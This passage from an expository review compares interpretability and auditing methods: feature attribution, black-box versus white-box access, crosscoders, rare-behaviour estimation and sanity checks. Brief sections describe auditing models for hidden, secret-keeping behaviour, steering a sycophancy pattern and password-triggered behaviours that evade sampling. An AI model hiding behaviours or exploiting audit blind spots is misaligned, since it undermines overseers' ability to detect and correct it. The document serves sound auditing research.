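| TreeSHAP's default, tree that asks about x2 first | 0.05 | −0.25 |
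| Values filled in from the ten rows, either tree or network A | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The scores in the last row depend only on the model's answers, and anyone could get them by running the model. TreeSHAP also gives these scores when set to treat the features as independent. Its default scores also depend on the order of the tree's questions, which doesn't affect any of the model's answers.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, found that the default version of TreeSHAP ranked features differently for two trees that compute exactly the same function. More data would not have fixed this. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of equivalent trees for which the scores have opposite signs. Filom and colleagues, who work for a US financial company, point out that American lenders must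 tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. A lender relying on these scores could therefore give the same applicant different reasons depending on which of two equivalent trees it used.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient can understate how much an input feature matters because it describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that affects the output.

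Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to this change. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

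Integrated gradients agrees with the Shapley values for network A when both inputs are on and the baseline is (0,0). The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and −1 on the second, so both scores are 0. But the two methods don't always agree. For a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

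Integrated gradients needs white-box access because it uses gradients. The same formula works on any model whose output changes continuously and has a gradient almost everywhere, and Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to two image networks, two text networks and one chemistry network. The method fails on trees because, like the two above, they are flat except at their thresholds. The gradient is 0 wherever it exists, so every score is 0, even though switching on x1 alone changes the output from 0 to 1.

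Whether this makes the method model-specific depends on how strictly we use the term. Allen and colleagues require a model-agnostic method to work on any model, and they list methods like this one as specific to deep learning. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also calls gradient methods "strictly model-specific". By that standard the equation's first half holds up well, since it is hard to think of any internal data that a decision tree and a neural network share. But the label then covers both integrated gradients, which works on most neural networks without modification, and a description of a single neuron in one version of Llama. A user who wants to know whether a tool will work on next year's model needs to distinguish the two.

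### Internals as a shortcut

Gradients are the same for any two networks that compute the same function, however different their weights. Scores from integrated gradients therefore depend on the weights only through the function they compute. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that Shapley values and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also have this property. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack it. Like gradient methods, they pass credit backwards through a network, but they use differences over large steps instead of gradients, so their scores can depend on how the network is built.

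If a score depends only on the function, it should be possible to estimate it from the model's answers. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, do this for integrated gradients. Their method, GEEX, adds random noise to the input, runs the model, multiplies the output by the noise, and averages over many samples. With normally distributed noise ε of variance σ², the estimate is

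gradient ≈ average of f(x + ε)·ε / σ²

If the output tends to be higher when the noise raises a feature, the average for that feature is positive. GEEX combines such estimates along the line from the baseline to the input. Cai and Wunder proved that with enough samples the scores add up to the change in output. On images, GEEX was competitive with methods that have full access to the model. In principle it can also work on trees, because the noise pushes some samples across the thresholds.

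Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that, as the number of samples grows, SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME converge to the same explanation. SmoothGrad needs gradients, while LIME needs only the model's outputs.

"Uses internals" covers two different situations. For integrated gradients, white-box access saves time and reduces noise, but an examiner with enough runs could learn much the same thing from inputs and outputs alone. A probe that reads the count of active inputs from network A's hidden layer is different, because no number of runs would show that the network stores this count. When someone argues that an audit needs white-box access, it helps to ask which situation they mean.

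### Sampling the user's turn

The other half of the equation, that a method which ignores internals fits every model, is more clearly false. User persona sampling ignores internals, but it depends on how chat models are trained. Developers train these models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Normally the model's input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes an answer. In user persona sampling, the examiner ends the input with a marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say next.

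To find behaviours that a model has learned to hide, one tool in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the model write as the user. Training a model to keep a secret mostly changes what it writes as the assistant, so it may still reveal the secret when writing as the user. *AuditBench* classes the tool as black-box because the tool uses only the model's text output.

The method doesn't work on the iris tree or an image classifier, because neither has a user's turn to write. It also doesn't suit every language model, since one that was never trained on conversations won't have learned to treat the marker as special. An examiner has to know the format the developers used and be able to control the raw text, including the markers, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

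Prefilling, another black-box tool in the same collection, forces the model to begin its answer with words the examiner chooses. It requires a model that writes from left to right. These methods are specific to a family of models because they depend on how those models take in and produce text, which an examiner can know without seeing the weights. This cell of the table will probably gain more methods, because people now interact with language models in many ways that have no equivalent for a classifier.

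### Comparing two architectures

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models. It takes both models' activations on the same text, turns them into a single list of learned features, and rebuilds each model's activations from that list. Researchers had previously used crosscoders only to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied them to models with different architectures, comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to match up the activations first because the models split text into tokens differently.

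Each feature in a crosscoder stands for one pattern of activations in model A, d_A, and another in model B, d_B. A simple measure of which model a feature belongs to is

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

R is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 for one that only model A has. Training favours shared features because they help rebuild both sets of activations. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89, so they still helped rebuild Qwen's activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and removed their connection to the other model. In tests on artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, though usually with more false alarms.

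One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. By steering the model with it, the researchers could increase or decrease censorship of sensitive topics. They also found that Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Turning up the American exceptionalism feature made Llama assert American superiority, but turning it down produced nothing they could interpret.

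To check that the shared features matched, they took a pattern that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without the crosscoder. They used the shared features to translate it into a pattern for Qwen. With that pattern, Qwen flattered users in a similar way.

Crosscoders need access to the internals of both models, but here they compare models from different developers. They are therefore more portable than the equation implies, although all four models are transformers. "Fits" can also refer to either the training method or the trained tool. The method works for many pairs of models, but each crosscoder works only for the pair it was trained on, and this one needed 100 million matched pairs of activations. A method described as portable may therefore still require new training for each use on different models.

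### Reading one model with another

Some tools read activations from a model other than the one they explain. DeepVID arranges images of digits on the screen using features from a separate image network. Wang and colleagues call DeepVID model-agnostic because these features are not intermediate data of the classifier being examined. The question in the table therefore has to specify which model's internals a method needs.

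Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the idea to text. They call the second model a reader, and the method works like this:

1. Collect texts, such as answers from several models to the same prompts.
2. Feed each text to the reader, Llama 3.3 70B, and record its activations at layer 50.
3. Use a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into 65,536 learned features, and keep each feature's highest value anywhere in the text.
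4. Count how often each feature appears in each model's answers, and look at those with the largest differences.
5. Have a language model write new labels for these features and summarise the differences as hypotheses, and have another check each hypothesis against the answers.

Using this method, Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in questions more often than other leading models did, by about 20 percentage points. They needed no access to Grok-4 beyond its answers. They also ran the method on the data used to train another model, Tulu-3, and found that maths problems in a certain format came with the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to repeat the phrase when given problems in that format. The same tool can therefore inspect either input data or output data, even though it uses a sparse autoencoder, which people normally think of as a tool for inspecting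 internals.

A reader shows what a text contains, but not how a model produced it. If the reader's sarcasm feature responds to Grok-4's answers, the answers are probably sarcastic, but Grok-4 may have no such feature. The reader can also miss some content. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features came with labels, perhaps because the company that trained the autoencoder had removed many of the harmful ones. An examiner who uses this reader to search for harmful text could miss some of it for that reason.

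The distinction disappears in one case, when the examiner feeds the original prompt and Llama's answer back into the same Llama model. The model reading the text is then the model under examination, and its activations are essentially those it had while writing, so the method belongs with the tools that need internals.

### Token probabilities and written reasoning

The line between output and intermediate data is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Wang and colleagues count a classifier's probabilities as output data, which makes sense because the classifier returns them. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but users usually see only the token the system picked. Two models might both answer "yes", one with a probability of 0.51 and the other with 0.99, and a reader couldn't tell the difference from the answers.

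Probabilities and the raw scores before softmax carry nearly the same information, so classing the first as output and the second as intermediate doesn't help much. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, softmax turned scores of 3.2 and 1.2 into probabilities of 0.74 and 0.10. The logarithm of 0.74/0.10 is 2.0, which is the difference between the scores. Anyone who has all the probabilities can therefore recover every raw score, apart from one constant added to all of them. A tool that needs raw scores can usually run on probabilities, so it is more useful to ask whether the developer makes either available.

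Written reasoning is harder to classify because its group depends on what we count as one run of the model. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If producing one token counts as a run, every word of the reasoning is output. If a run is the whole process from question to answer, the reasoning comes in the middle, and later tokens depend on it much as network A's output depends on h1 and h2.

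Unlike activations, though, written reasoning is in ordinary language, and an examiner can edit it and let the model continue without changing the model's weights. It therefore seems best to treat it as output data when the developer shows it and as intermediate data when the developer hides it. This rule is based on access and doesn't settle whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Tools that inspect written reasoning are another exception to the equation, since they need no activations but work only on models that write their reasoning down.

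### Sorting by technique

These exceptions might suggest that we should stop sorting tools by the data they inspect. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a good case for sorting by technique. They look at methods that give credit for a model's output to its input features, its training examples or its components, such as neurons. Three separate research communities developed these methods, but the same techniques keep appearing:

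| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Switching off a neuron |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Integrated gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear formula | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The first row is the easiest to follow. Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square and runs the model again. Leave-one-out removes an example from the training data and trains the model again. Switching off a neuron sets its activation to zero partway through a run. In each case the score is

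score = output with everything − output without the item

With both of network A's inputs on, the output is 0. Switching off x1 changes it to 1, so x1 scores −1. Switching off h2 instead changes it to 2, so h2 scores −2. We can score a training example the same way. In the last leaf of the iris tree, 38 of the 39 training flowers were *Iris virginica*. If we remove the other flower and the retrained tree has the same splits, the leaf's probability for this species rises from 97.4% to 100%, so that flower scores −2.6 percentage points.

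The methods in the gradient row estimate the effect of a change instead of using these repeated runs. Attribution patching multiplies the planned change in an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In network A the gradient for h2 is −2, so lowering h2 from 1 to 0 should change the output by (−1)·(−2) = 2, which is correct. The estimate is exact here because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden values, but it is approximate in a large model. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. Influence functions similarly estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining, and researchers have applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

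The methods in the last row extend LIME. Datamodels fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which examples were in the training set, and COAR predicts it based on which components are switched on.

Sorting this way puts together methods that the data-based grouping separates. Zhang and colleagues note that KernelSHAP is one of eight well-known methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, that amount to fitting a simple model near a given input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly sort such methods by five mathematical choices, which include the baseline and the way of altering the input but not access. Methods that make different choices can disagree widely. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

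A table of techniques can also suggest new methods. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had used second-order gradients, which measure how gradients change, for input features and training examples but not for components. Grouping tools by the data they inspect would not have revealed this gap.

Zhang and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the three research areas have done well separately and have different goals. For instance, someone who scores training examples to choose a smaller training set should compare the method with other ways of choosing one. Zhang and colleagues accept this but argue that a shared view can still lead to new ideas. They also discuss the objection that researchers already divide methods for input features into model-agnostic and model-specific. They agree that this division helps people choose a method, but say it can't be extended to components,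 because methods for components are "inherently model-specific".

Switching off a part works on any model that has parts. In a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, we could remove one tree and see how the answer changes. A neural network has different parts, but the method is the same.

A more serious objection is that these techniques don't cover everything. Zhang and colleagues concede that sparse autoencoders and nonlinear surrogates don't fit their scheme, but reply that it covers most representative methods. This is probably true of methods that assign credit, but less true of interpretability as a whole, because much recent work on language models uses probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders, which mostly describe what a model represents.

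A method's technique is also a poor guide to whether a user can run it. All three methods in the first row of the table subtract one output from another, but their requirements are very different. A paying customer can grey out part of an image and send it in again. Switching off a neuron requires the ability to change activations during a run. Leave-one-out requires the training data, the training code and enough computing power to retrain the model for every example. An examiner who can't get the training data can rule out almost the whole middle column without knowing how any of its methods work.

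## Whether behaviour alone shows how a model works

Network A computes "exclusive or" by counting the inputs that are on and correcting the count when both are. Network B is the same size, but it compares the inputs instead:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- output = h1 + h2

| x1 | x2 | Hidden values in A | Hidden values in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
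| 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The networks give the same four answers, but their hidden values hold different information. Network B's hidden values show which input is on when only one is, but they don't distinguish "both on" from "both off". Network A's hidden values distinguish those two cases but don't show which single input is on. Someone who has only the four answers can't tell which network produced them.

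If the network also accepts fractions, one more query, at (0.5, 0.5), distinguishes A from B. Network A's hidden values are then 1 and 0, so it returns 1. Network B's hidden values are both 0, so it returns 0.

If both inputs stay between 0 and 1, the possible inputs form a square. The networks agree along its edges and disagree everywhere inside, so the examiner has to choose this query from inside it. An examiner who starts from one of the four original cases and varies one input at a time, as the plots in the What-If Tool do, would stay on the edges and get identical curves for both networks.

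Networks can differ internally and still give the same output for every input. If we double the weights into network A's h1 and halve the weight from h1 to the output, h1 doubles for every input but the output stays the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies such changes in networks without ReLU. The hidden layers of these networks can change continuously while the output stays fixed, and the different versions vary in their sensitivity to noise. In our doubled version, an error of 0.1 in h1 changes the output by 0.05 instead of 0.1.

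### The same accuracy from different workings

Training can also produce networks that behave alike but use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces (9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock). Small changes to the settings or starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms from the same training data, and some networks ran several in parallel.

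He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which hidden units carried the answer, they copied the activations of a few units from a run on one sequence into a run on another, and checked whether the output matched the answer for the first sequence. The smallest set that worked at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

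They also constructed two noisy systems, one in which four units feed back into each other and one in which the signal passes along a chain. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output two steps later cannot tell the systems apart in any number of trials, because both give each answer with exactly the same probability. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

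This equivalence holds only at that delay. He and colleagues note that a different recording or intervention breaks every equivalence they constructed, much as (0.5, 0.5) separates networks A and B. "The same behaviour" therefore always means the same behaviour under certain tests, so readers should know which tests were used.

### How many queries it takes

An examiner can try every combination of network A's on-off inputs, but this quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. There are 2^n combinations for n inputs, or about 10^236 for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels.

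The usual alternative is to sample. Suppose a model does something harmful on a fraction p of inputs, and an examiner tries N inputs at random. Each query misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N

Suppose a random query triggers a behaviour with probability p. If p is one in a million, 100,000 independent queries have about a 90% chance of missing the behaviour. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that an examiner needs about ln(1/η)/p random queries to find the behaviour with probability 1 − η, or roughly 3/p for a 95% chance.

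| Share of inputs with the behaviour | Chance that 100,000 random queries all miss it | Queries for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.99% | 3 billion |

In the worst case, choosing each query based on earlier answers hardly helps. If the triggering inputs are scattered randomly among the others and the model behaves normally on all other inputs, a normal answer gives no hint about where the triggers are. Srivastava proved that in this case N queries find a trigger with probability at most N·p, which is 10% in the example, compared with 9.5% for random queries. Real models are usually easier to search because similar inputs tend to get similar outputs, so later queries can often build on a partial success.

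A failed search also gives little information about how rare the behaviour is. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, the average over a sample is almost always zero whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20. This matters because deployed models process billions of queries a day, while a typical evaluation has hundreds to thousands, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about a thousand times daily.

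A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on another try. Jones and colleagues learn more from each query by estimating the probability that it succeeds, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities of particular words. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so the second is a quarter lower. The method assumes the same proportional fall for each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives 5.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.9 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore succeed about 2% of the time.

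When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This method improves on counting failures and doesn't use the model's activations. But it assumes that test queries resemble the ones the model will get in use, and that danger rises gradually from one query to the next. It probably wouldn't detect a behaviour that a secret password switches on, because queries without the password would show no sign of it.

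Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used access to a small language model's internals to estimate the probability that it outputs a given token, when that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method starts with a sample of final-layer activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, replaces the rest with varied copies of those kept, and repeats. If a tenth are kept each round and it takes six rounds to reach the token, the estimate is one in a million.

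The method does not need to find a text that triggers the output, whereas searches for such texts often found none and returned an estimate of zero. But it relies on a fitted description of typical activations, and any error in that description carries over to the estimate. Parulekar and Liu tested it on models with one, two and four layers, so it is unclear how well it would work on a large model.

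### The impossibility theorems for feature scores

Many users don't query a model themselves. They compute a score for each input feature and draw conclusions from the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for an important group of methods this can be no better than guessing. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

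- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

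Networks A and B show a problem with completeness. Suppose a single variable, t, sets both inputs, so that x1 = x2 = t. As t goes from 0 to 1, network A's output rises to 1 and falls back to 0, while network B's stays at 0. With a baseline of t = 0, every complete method must give t a score of 0 in both networks when t is 1, because the output equals the baseline output. The scores are the same even though lowering t to 0.9 raises network A's output to 0.2 and leaves network B's at 0.

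The score can also change when the network's outputs near the input stay the same. If we altered network A to return 5 at t = 0 but left it unchanged near t = 1, the score at t = 1 would become −5.

The general result needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model behaves that way and receives that score.

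"No better than guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model depends on a certain feature near a certain input. Sensitivity is the probability that the user says yes when it does, and specificity is the probability that the user says no when it doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. Someone who ignores the model and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that every rule based only on these scores satisfies

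specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two can never add up to more than 1, which a guesser already achieves.

Because a worst-case theorem may not apply to the networks people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues tested the scores on ten trained networks for each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no better than guessing on images.

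This is not a case for white-box access. The theorems cover integrated gradients, which needs a model's gradients, but not LIME, which needs only outputs. The plain gradient separates the two networks at t = 1, where it is −2 for network A and 0 for network B, but an examiner without access to gradients can separate them just as well by running each network at t = 1 and t = 0.9.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. To test whether a feature matters, they sample values near the input and say yes if the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount, ε. This never gives a false alarm, and with n queries its sensitivity is

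1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

where δ is how far the feature may move and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. This has the same form as the calculation for rare behaviours. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together, and for ten features it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%.

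The guarantee depends on L, which the examiner has to know or assume. Suppose we know that changing either input of our small network by some amount never changes the output by more than that amount. The four original answers then allow any output from 0 to 1 at (0.5, 0.5), and networks A and B give the two extremes. More queries narrow the range, but without a limit like this, no finite number of queries can establish anything certain about the outputs for the inputs in between.

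Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the problem to other kinds of explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and Shapley values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. A gradient gives the slope at one point, but a differentiable function can bend right beside it. These explanations become informative if the user knows that the model is simple, for example that the tree is shallow. Gradients also become informative if they are guaranteed to hold throughout a region.

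*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that when features are correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, and that scoring groups of features can work in these cases.

### Many explanations from the same internals

Reading a model's internals doesn't lead to a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of candidate explanations. One network computes "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three units each.

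They tried two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what its units do. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. To interpret a circuit, they assigned each unit a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations in which every gate fitted.

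The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that carry out its steps. The researchers tested each match by replacing a unit's activation with its value from another input and checking that the output changed as it would if the model were running the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, possibly because it left fewer spare units, but this effect levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

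Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two agree on every unit except the output. The output is "not the first unit" in one interpretation and "the second unit and not the first" in the other. These disagree only when both units are off, which doesn't happen for any of the four inputs. The counts of interpretations therefore overstate the problem, but the problem remains because the 85 circuits use different parts of the network.

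More recent work has looked for the same problem in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but each worked well on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits were different samples of one mechanism. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable, so researchers have to test whether circuits are interchangeable in each case.

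In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested how much of a group of neurons is needed to change which answer a model prefers. To answer one question with "Scar", the model first has to work out an intermediate answer, that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character?" made the model answer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and did the same for other questions of this type in three small language models. Often a few neurons were enough. Among the questions where the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Such pairs were less common when the model was confident of its original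 answer.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because these values hardly varied between questions. The model needed the neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they held anything about a particular city. A drop in performance after zeroing neurons is therefore not enough to show that they store the relevant facts.

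Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. That seems right for many practical purposes. Someone who wants to stop a behaviour needs only one intervention that works, even if another would work too. Uniqueness matters more when someone claims to have found *the* mechanism, or concludes that a model is safe because one circuit looks harmless.

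Researchers can also make claims that remain true however many circuits there are. He et al. tested claims of the form "some set of at most k attention heads is enough to carry the answer" in seven language models. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.) They confirmed 220 of 223 such claims, with a 5% limit on the risk of confirming a false one. Showing that a set is the smallest possible takes more work, because researchers must rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. In three models of one family that recall capital cities almost perfectly, this gave an exact minimum of two heads for one model and three for each of the others.

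### Which questions behaviour can settle

Behaviour alone can answer a question about a model's outputs when someone can try the inputs that matter. If a rejected applicant asks whether a higher income would have changed the decision, running the model once more with that income gives the answer. A single example can also prove that a fault exists or that two models differ. For faults that aren't too rare, random queries give a good estimate of how often they occur.

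It is much harder to show from behaviour that a model never does something. An examiner can do it by trying every input, if there are few enough, or by combining queries with a known limit on how fast the output can change. Otherwise the weights are better evidence, at least in a small network. Network A's weights prove that its output never exceeds 1, because the output is 0 when the sum of the inputs is negative, equals the sum when it is between 0 and 1, and falls steadily after that. No finite set of queries alone could prove this. A large language model's weights contain the same kind of information, but nobody can yet derive such guarantees from them for most of the behaviours people worry about.

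Determining what a model stores or which steps it takes requires internal evidence, though outputs can rule out some answers. An output of 1 at (0.5, 0.5) proves that a network isn't network B, but not that it counts its inputs, because other networks also return 1 there.

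## Which tools find more when the answer is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most of what a trained model does, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found it. To test the tools, researchers can plant something in a model, such as a bias or a secret, and see which tools recover it. They can also destroy what a model has learned and see whether a tool's results change.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods for drawing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. These methods use gradients, so they need white-box access. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the maps at each step.

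Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, the method OoDAnalyzer uses for its heatmaps. Guided Backprop maps barely changed, even after the network had lost everything it had learned. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Its maps look a lot like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using any model.

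The signs of the integrated gradients scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the scores did depend on the model. But people could still make out the shape of a bird in the picture, because the method multiplies gradients by the input. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the randomized network's map for a sensible explanation. White-box access to the model's internals didn't guarantee that these methods' pictures contained much information about those internals.

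Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had influenced the result. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a random network's map may highlight the digit, just as a correct map for a trained network would. They therefore built images for which they knew the right answer. Many had a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit, and one network learned to identify the shape while another learned the digit. Guided Backprop highlighted the object each network had learned to identify, and its maps for a random network looked different.

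This objection is fair, although the evidence is mostly example pictures. Guided Backprop can evidently reveal something about a model, but on images with a single object, a user still can't tell from its map whether the network has learned anything.

The same problem came up later with sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual summary scores are often similar for trained and random models. *SAEBench* (2025) found a clearer difference with tests that use labelled data. Autoencoders from a trained model did significantly better on most of these tests, although those from a random model did better on one.

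### Formulae with an exact answer

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, tested feature scores on networks that compute logical formulae, such as "x1 and (x2 or x3)". They defined the true importance of an input as

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing this one alters the output. Take "x1 or x2" with both inputs on. Switching off x1 does nothing until x2 is also off, so k is 1 and each input scores ½. For network A with both inputs on, switching off either input changes the output immediately, so k is 0 and each input scores 1. The Shapley values for that case, with a baseline of (0,0), were both 0.

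They generated ten random formulae for each number of inputs from three to ten, and trained networks that computed them perfectly. They then measured how far each tool's scores were from the true ones, with 0 for a perfect match. These are the averages for ten inputs:

| Tool | What it needs | Formulae with only "and" and "or" | Formulae that may include "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|---|
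| B-ReX | Outputs | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | Internals | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | Outputs | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | 0.206 | 0.303 |
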